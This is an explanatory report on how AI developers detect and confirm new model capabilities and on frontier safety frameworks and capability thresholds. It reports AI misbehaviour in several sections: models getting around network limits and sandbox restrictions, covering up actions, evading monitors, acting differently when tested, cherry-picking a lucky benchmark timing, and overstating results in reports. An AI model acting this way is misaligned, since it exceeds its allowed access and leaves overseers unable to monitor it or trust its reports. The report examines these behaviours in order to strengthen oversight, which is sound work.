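For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models served as the breakpoint. To see why the choice matters, suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each gains 5 points except the latest, which gains 15. With the breakpoint at the previous model, the recent rate is 30 points a year and the earlier rate is 10, so the ratio is 3.0. Moving the breakpoint back one model adds a 5-point gain to the recent period, which lowers the recent rate to 20 points a year and the ratio to 2.0.

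Saturation also affects the index, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the estimate of its capability unusually uncertain. When Anthropic varied the data and the method, the trend still steepened, but by very different amounts. A single point above a trend may be an exception. According to *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July and was the first Opus model on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more likely.

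Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its research, because its policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one. A slope ratio cannot show the cause of a change, since the same bend could come from AI assistance, more computation, better data or a human discovery. The company had to interview its researchers to argue that they were responsible for the bend. It also points out that the index reflects past work. If AI help did cause the bend, that help came from the earlier models that staff used while building Mythos Preview, so the ratio is weak evidence of what Mythos Preview itself will contribute.

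An index also cannot identify which ability is new. If a model's score rises from 0 to 80% on one of 200 benchmarks and stays the same on the rest, the index will barely change. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) identifies a further problem, which is that the main factor behind a large set of scores may be little more than model size. Kearns therefore models how size affects capabilities, and then how capabilities affect scores. This approach predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than the existing method. Using it on the newest models would require their sizes, which leading developers rarely publish.

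### Searching with another model

Developers can also look for abilities that nobody has listed. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be the same model. The search repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random selection of earlier tasks from an archive.
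2. It writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions and a scoring method, then checks for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, and the results go into the archive as a capability if it consistently succeeds or as a weakness if it consistently fails.

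With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task, at about ten cents per task. The model unexpectedly solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from complete.

Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks. The scoring passed wrong answers somewhat more often than it failed right ones. This matters for detection because a surprising new ability is most likely to show up on a task that is hard to grade.

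The choice of scientist, the model that invents the tasks, affects what the search finds. Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more abstract and interdisciplinary, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists. But models trained on similar text may overlook the same tasks, so even several scientists may miss an important one.

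The experiments covered only written tasks with a single reply, so they could not have revealed skills such as exploit writing, which needs tools and long working sessions. A developer could still save the archive and rerun its tasks on every checkpoint, much as the researchers reran GPT-4o's tasks on Llama 3-8B. This would show when an ability appeared, if an earlier search had found a task for it.

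Later systems use the idea in different ways. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses the instruction to look for surprising capabilities or failures. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a more systematic method, in which a model divides a chosen field into skills and an algorithm reduces the number of tests needed by selecting which skill to test next. In mathematics, the method covered 78 skills with more than 8,500 tasks. It examines a field in detail, but someone still has to choose the field.

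### Reading transcripts

Training and internal use produce far more transcripts than any test. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Opus 4.6 summarised each one and rated how surprising or concerning the model's behaviour was, and researchers read a selection. This search is broader than a test of named skills because it looks for any surprising behaviour. However, a weaker model may not recognise everything a stronger one is doing.

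The chance that a search finds a rare behaviour depends mostly on the number of transcripts searched. If the behaviour occurs at rate *r*, the chance of at least one case in *n* independent transcripts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. When *r* is small, the chance of seeing none is about exp(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case therefore takes about 3/*r* transcripts.

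| Rate of the behaviour | Transcripts for a 95% chance of a case | Chance of a case in 10,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1% |

This helps explain what Anthropic caught during training and what it missed. Attempts to get around network limits occurred in about 0.05% of training episodes, often enough for one to show up in 6,000 transcripts. Cover-ups were much rarer. In internal use, monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from the company's coding tool.

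A monitor can overlook the behaviour even when a transcript contains it. If it occurs in one in a million transcripts and the monitor recognises half of all cases, six million transcripts are needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one case. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary transcripts, reviewers of three million will have to sort about 3,000 false alarms from three real cases. Alerts also have to reach someone who acts on them, and detection delays became a problem in the incidents of July 2026.

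Reviewers are more likely to find a rare behaviour if they concentrate on the transcripts where they expect it to occur. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was most likely to work around a restriction when it lacked the access a task required or when a fault blocked its usual tools. Suppose all the cases of a one-in-a-million behaviour occur in the 1% of transcripts where something blocks the model. Within that group the rate is one in 10,000, so a random sample of 30,000 transcripts has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. However, reviewers need to guess correctly where the behaviour will occur.

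The arithmetic also holds only if future use resembles past use. Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more common in other settings. Even perfect monitoring can't reveal an ability that nobody uses. For example, staff at a software company may give a model millions of coding jobs without ever asking for help with laboratory work.

Models may also become harder to monitor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that monitoring may miss more of what the model does.

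### Staff reports, surveys and outside testers

Employees often notice a change before it shows up in measurements, but their first impressions tend to exaggerate it. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff reported several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up on each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written. The company checked only positive claims, so it learned less about contributions staff had overlooked.

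Surveys are more systematic but depend on how people understand the questions. Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffold. With so few respondents, one changed answer would move the result by almost 6 percentage points. The numbers for the previous model fell after the company discussed the question with respondents. It expected the same this time but did not hold the discussions.

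In another survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles the pace of research, partly because promising ideas still need large experiments and computing power is limited. The productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times as large to double the pace. That estimate depends on an assumption about how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which outsiders can't easily check.

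Outside testers can bring problems that the developer has never seen. One group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, so the solution could not have been in the training data. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to reach and test those four. They also found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, and noted that the problem was unusually easy to check. Time limits restricted the number of experiments, so the model may have been capable of more.

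Testers may also find things they were not looking for. A partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its restricted environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends testing models more often on long, realistic projects. Evaluators run only a few, help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and read its logs closely instead of relying on one score. Such projects can give early warning of an ability that automatic grading would miss. With so few attempts, however, evaluators can learn that a model sometimes succeeds but not how often.

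### Signals inside the network

Interpretability tools may reveal information that a model's words and actions don't show. Researchers can train a program to break the model's internal activity into features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas, and then track which features are active. Another tool describes the activity briefly in ordinary language. When early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules, Anthropic found active features related to concealment and strategic manipulation, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. In a small number of training episodes, the model also appeared to consider, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work.

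These signals are better evidence of what a model recognises than of what it can do. A network may represent the idea of a software flaw without being able to exploit one. Like Howe's alarm for copying, these signals usually help find a new ability only if researchers already know what it looks like inside the network. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current tools are good enough for the failures that matter most.

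### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods are less reliable if a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. It may deliberately do badly, which would hide an ability, or cheat, which would inflate the score.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. It asked 12 models up to five short questions about each of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, such as whether anyone would act on the answer in the transcript or only score it. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

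Results depended on the wording of the questions and on which model had written the real transcripts. Questions that worked well for one model could leave another near chance. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they assume a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice by itself. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

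Internal signals give some idea of what models notice without being asked. Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company used a different measure, which counts only transcripts where awareness of being tested seems to influence something the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

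Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models' behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers suppressed or strengthened the internal signs of test awareness. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

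If a model can recognize tests, developers can rely more on observing it in real work. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, when Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than recent models had, Anthropic turned to pilot use by its staff and to test environments it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. Real work largely avoids the recognition problem, but it gives the model access to company systems before anyone knows what it can do there.

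## How to confirm that a new ability is real

Tests, transcripts and staff reports can suggest that a model has a new ability, but each can mislead. Confirming the ability means showing that it is real, repeatable and correctly described. Three research claims from 2026 show how much the difficulty of confirmation varies. Computer checks settled one within a day, physicists had to correct their own answers to settle another, and outsiders lack the evidence to settle the third.

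### What a striking result still needs

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview one test that meets most of the standards for confirmation. The model had to study a small set of laboratory measurements, predict how well other RNA sequences would work, and design better ones. Nobody had published the sequences, so it could not have memorised the answers. Skilled people from the American job market had spent two to three hours on the same task, and an outside company, Dyno, graded the model's work against the same rubric. The model's average score over eight attempts beat at least three-quarters of the people on both parts of the task, but not the best person on either. The result supports a narrow claim about a couple of hours' work on one kind of problem. Anthropic says the implications for longer tasks are unclear.

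Averaging over several attempts matters because a single good result may be luck. When a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 further experiments after it had finished improving the code, mostly repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. It noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded 7.473 as "NEW BEST". Anthropic puts that result about two standard deviations below the typical one. If the timings follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of runs will be that fast by chance, so 100 repeats have a 90% chance of producing at least one.

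Repeat tests should also include new tasks, since a model may have mastered only a few cases. For this reason, Anthropic repeated its Firefox test without the two flaws behind nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes. The older Sonnet 4.6 did better on the new version, apparently because it had been spending its time on those two flaws, which looked promising but which it could not exploit.

The people who judge a claim should have nothing to gain from the answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a friendly reviewer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also distinguish four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at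 the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, so even outside confirmation of a new ability still rests partly on the company's word.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. They had checked four things:

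1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar, easier one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They ran on an exported copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

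Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded much of this work on the day of release. By that evening, all 175,187 parts of the proof had compiled, and an independent checker had accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. That would weaken the test's independence in most fields, but anyone could run these checks without Claude Code.

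The claim was easy to confirm because mathematicians had long agreed on the question and a computer could check the answer, so nobody had to trust its author. There was no proof for the model to memorise, and people had tried and failed to solve the problem for more than 160 years.

The certificate covers the proof and does not mention Claude, so it does not show how much of the work the model did. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. An oversight body would want to know whether someone with less expertise could have got the same result from the model. The finished proof does not show that. A full record of the sessions might help, and so would giving the model to weaker mathematicians with a different open problem.

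### The CRISPR-like system

CRISPR is an unusual pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA that became the basis of a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery that Claude agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, then narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combined an enzyme that biologists already knew with a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats.

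Other biologists can check fairly easily that the pattern exists. Anthropic's scientists also showed in the laboratory that infection with one such virus produces short RNA copies of the array, so the repeats probably do something, but nobody knows what. Nobody has shown that the system can edit genes.

It is much harder to confirm that the finding was new and that Claude made it largely alone. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that unpublished work from the doctorate contained "essentially the same finding". Mestre had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work, but finds it more plausible that the search relied more on human direction and earlier knowledge than the company suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really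 make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, covers the same dispute. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

Other scientists disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin described such systems as good at "grunt work" under expert direction, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the change was real, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data.

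Anyone could examine the Riemann proof, but the important evidence here is private. An independent reviewer would need Mestre's dated drafts, the exact prompt, the agents' logs and a way to search the training data. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded the drafts, and with a prompt written by someone who knows little biology. If the new agents singled out the same system, the company's account would be much more convincing. The result would also concern an oversight body more, because far more people can use an ability that doesn't depend on expert direction.

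### TheoPhysEval

TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics. It began in spring 2026, when the physicist Suvrat Raju gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model came close enough to the answer that Raju and a colleague began asking other physicists for similar problems. Using only unpublished work ruled out memorised answers, but Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that contributors had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project for the test.

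The problems have definite answers. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) reproduces a sample question whose answer is a single number, the central charge of a particular physical system. Graders can compare a submitted number with the answer key without judging the reasoning behind it.

GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 90% at first. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), the researchers showed the model the human answers that differed from its own, and it still responded that the humans were wrong. Several contributors rechecked their work and found small mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) reports a final score of 98%, or 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

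The contributors, who had no reason to want their own answers overturned, settled the matter by redoing the calculations. The model's persistence was not evidence in itself, since models also repeat wrong answers when challenged. But if researchers recheck just the disagreements, corrections can only raise a score. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

The scores of the models tested changed little when they lost access to web search and research papers, which Raju takes as a sign that they have memorised much of the literature. Memorisation alone does not explain the result, because the answers were unpublished, but these models may do less well in a field with little literature to learn from. The human baseline is Raju's estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Timing experts on the same problems would be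 more reliable.

Faulty answer keys seem to be common in physics tests. Sous notes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and that GPT-6 Astra did no better. Sous and colleagues, mostly at Yale, had physicists regrade answers on six widely used tests. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong contained physics errors. The rest were marked wrong because of problems such as ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers and bad grading. After the researchers fixed the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%.

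Mistakes in an answer key can hide an ability, and a company that relied on such a test to check for a dangerous skill would be falsely reassured. Checking a model's failures takes experts who are at least as good as the model, and they are becoming harder to find. Raju does not plan a second edition of TheoPhysEval. Huxiu observes that, on calculations people can grade, the skill of the people who set the problems now limits what a test can measure.

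### Research claims inside companies

Companies face the same difficulty with their own staff's reports. The early claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions looked weaker on follow-up, in some cases because it was unclear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had pieced together the full timeline. A log of who suggested what, kept during the work, would have made credit easier to assign.

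A model's own account is no substitute for such a log. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, but the models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results reflect both invention and recall.

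The Mythos Preview system card contains smaller examples. The model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and told a user that the run was complete. When asked whether Anthropic's software interface would accept two user messages in a row, it gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. The user then asked it to test this, and a single request showed that the interface would accept them. Reviewers should work from raw results wherever they can and treat a model's summary as a claim to check.

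### The panel to verify artificial general intelligence

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A lot of money depended on the panel's verdict, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In their announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or say what test they would apply.

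The panel has since lost most of its purpose. In April 2026, the companies revised their agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress.

Even under the original terms, the panel would have been of limited use for safety. It would have met only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it would never have reviewed an ability that the company overlooked or kept quiet about. AGI is also too broad a category, because a model could be dangerous at one task long before it outperformed people at most kinds of work. A panel that confirmed specific abilities, using a test fixed in advance, would have an easier and more useful question to answer.

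### How sure a body must be before it acts

Confirmation can take months, and a dangerous ability could do harm in the meantime. How much certainty an oversight body needs depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected ability is real, *C* the cost of a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss if the body fails to restrict a model that is dangerous. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and not restricting has an expected cost of *pL*. Restriction is the better choice when

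*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

| Loss from a missed danger, compared with the cost of an unneeded restriction | Restrict when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 20 times | About 5% |
| 100 times | About 1% |

If *L* is 20 times *C*, the body should act on a suspicion even if it is probably wrong. Restricting a model can require a lower standard of evidence than announcing a discovery, because a scientist usually loses little by waiting for more evidence.

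The simple rule assumes that a restriction prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, because other companies' models have the same ability or some users get around the restriction, the threshold in the 20-to-1 case rises to about 9%. *C* should also include more than lost sales, such as the software flaws left unrepaired when a model that can repair them is restricted.

A temporary restriction is often easier to justify than a permanent one, and the case for imposing it before the ability is confirmed is strongest when it prevents a step that nobody can undo. Suppose a year's restriction would cost *C*, and the body needs two weeks to confirm the ability. A two-week restriction costs about *C*/26. If the harm would build up evenly over the year, two weeks of it is also about *L*/26, so the threshold stays at 5%. But some harm is immediate and irreversible, as when a company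 publishes a model's weights. If all of *L* is at stake in those two weeks, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

Anthropic has acted on uncertain evidence several times, including in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. The company also found it hard to be sure whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but applied its strong real-time filters anyway. In 2025, it had taken a similar precaution with the safeguards it calls ASL-3.

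The body should use the results of the confirmation work to decide whether to keep the restriction. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the ability is real, and runs a test that detects a real ability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A positive result raises the probability to 47%, so the restriction stays. A negative result lowers it to 2.4%, below the 5% threshold, so the body can lift the restriction. If the test detects a real ability only half the time, perhaps because of poor elicitation, a negative result leaves the probability at 5.8%, and the restriction should stay until someone has run a better test.

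### When the costs are guesses

Reviewers can estimate *C* and *L* only roughly, but the threshold depends only on their ratio, and a rough ratio is often enough. If reviewers agree that a missed danger would be between 10 and 100 times as bad as an unneeded restriction, the threshold is between 1% and 9%. They should restrict a model if they put the probability at 20%, even if they disagree about the ratio within that range. At 4%, the decision depends on the ratio, so their next step is to estimate it more precisely.

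A body that refuses to estimate these harms is still guessing at them. If it waits until it is 95% sure before acting, it treats an unneeded restriction as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Few people would defend that ratio for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Writing the estimates down at least lets others challenge them. That matters because the company bears most of the harm from an unneeded restriction (*C*) while the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger (*L*), so the company has a reason to overestimate *C* and underestimate *L*.

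The objection is more serious for extreme losses. If someone values *L* at a million times *C*, the threshold is one in a million, and no test could show that a model is safe enough to avoid restriction. An oversight body that followed the formula would then restrict every model because of a number that nobody can check. It can guard against this by requiring specific evidence about the model, such as a test result or a troubling transcript, before it applies the formula. But it will then sometimes fail to act on a danger that left no such evidence.

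## The case for thresholds fixed in advance and reclassification

An oversight body finds it hardest to weigh these costs fairly when a model is finished and customers are waiting. The company has paid for the training, a competitor may be about to release something similar, and each week of delay costs revenue. Staff who urge caution may have only days to show that an unexpected ability is dangerous. Supporters of fixed thresholds therefore want the body to decide beforehand which abilities matter and what must happen when a model reaches the threshold for each, while nobody knows whose launch the decision will delay. If a model later showed an unexpected ability, the body would only have to decide whether it had reached the threshold.

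Supporters of thresholds fixed in advance would rather not depend on decisions like Anthropic's to restrict Mythos Preview, which its policy did not require. A company under more pressure could have left the model unrestricted without breaking a promise.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will take certain steps before going further. In 2023, METR introduced the idea of company safety policies built around such promises. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

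A full commitment has five parts. Suppose a company worries that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon:

1. The threat model describes who might do the harm, how, and what stops them now. The company might conclude that people with a science degree mostly lack practical laboratory skill.
2. The threshold is the level of ability at which a model would remove that obstacle.
3. The early-warning test measures something safer and easier to grade, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures. Its pass mark is low enough to leave time to prepare.
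4. The required safeguards might include filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft of its weights.
5. The halt is a promise to stop release, or even training, if the safeguards are not ready.

A mistake in the threat model affects everything based on it. OpenAI, for example, assumes that a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so its four tests for that threat all concern laboratory troubleshooting. If novices could get around the obstacle some other way, all four tests might miss it.

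If a policy does not require a halt, a company that falls behind on its safeguards can keep developing and releasing models. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

### How three companies define their levels

The best-known policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which relied more on fixed thresholds than its 2026 replacement, version 3.

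| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Capability thresholds, each tied to an AI Safety Level | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Areas | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The same weapons as Anthropic; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
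| When a full assessment is due | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | Before any deployment that might reach a level its safeguards do not yet cover | Before the first outside release of a new leading model, and after some large gains |
| When the evidence is unclear | Act as if the model has passed the threshold | An advisory group judges all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests | Experts assess how close the model is |

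An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a package of measures against misuse and theft. When version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one of the listed weapons. ASL-3 requires protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by most attackers, but not by states that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

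Effective compute, which helps determine when Anthropic must test again, counts better methods as well as more hardware. If a company doubles its training computation and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic then has to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold. Testers must use versions without safety training, which could hide an ability, and must allow for the tools a realistic attacker would have. If Anthropic can't show this, it treats the threshold as passed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they inform the board before release.

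OpenAI bases its levels on severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", but a high score does not by itself determine a model's level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

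Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. An "alert threshold" set below that level is meant to trigger before a model could reach it untested. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks. It also adopted stricter security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

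Google DeepMind's framework has a large gap for research deployment. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. The framework's rules for AI research and misalignment do cover high-risk internal use. OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply from development onwards, which became important in August 2026.

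### Claude Opus 4 and the first High ratings

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed the weapons threshold, but the model's knowledge of the subject had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Under the policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic added real-time filters for a narrow set of weapons-related requests and tightened the protection of the model's weights. It ruled out the need for ASL-4, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

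OpenAI gave its first High rating, for biology and chemistry, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. This too was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company had warned in June that its models were approaching that level and had begun to strengthen its safeguards, so it did not have to improvise them at launch.

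In February 2026, OpenAI rated a model High in cybersecurity for the first time: GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI again acted without proof that the model had reached that level. It added safeguards and began a programme that gives vetted defenders access with fewer refusals.

In all three cases, the company applied a higher tier to a new model at launch. None of the cases required the company to take a tool away from existing customers, which would be a harder test of its commitment.

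### Astra and the first Critical rating

The next step up in cybersecurity took only six months. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model is Critical in this area if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

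OpenAI acted before confirming that the model had the ability. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights and monitored all its work as an agent, including during training. Internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements had to pause.

On 1 September, the company confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's security experts had told the model to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They could supervise it but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had taken control of a computer through the browser. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had the model try the official release. It succeeded in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system also succeeded within 12 hours.

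Other evidence was less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench but says the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. Its success rate was 31.5% on a set of flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

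OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced security skills. The Safety Advisory Group recommended the launch, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. In the weeks before the release, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It had also postponed some large training runs for future versions, the main one until 28 August. Some of these delays had begun earlier, in response to one of the July 2026 testing incidents.

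This is the best evidence so far that a threshold written in advance can change what a company does. OpenAI had defined Critical 16 months earlier and had to explain its response to the test results in those terms. It is less clear that the halt rule worked as written. The framework requires a halt when a model has reached Critical and extra safeguards when the company forecasts that it will. OpenAI treated Astra as a possible case, which allowed it to pause some of the work and continue the rest under tighter controls. A rule like Anthropic's, which treats an unresolved case as if the model had crossed the threshold, would have required OpenAI to stop until it had specified the safeguards.

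### Moving a model down

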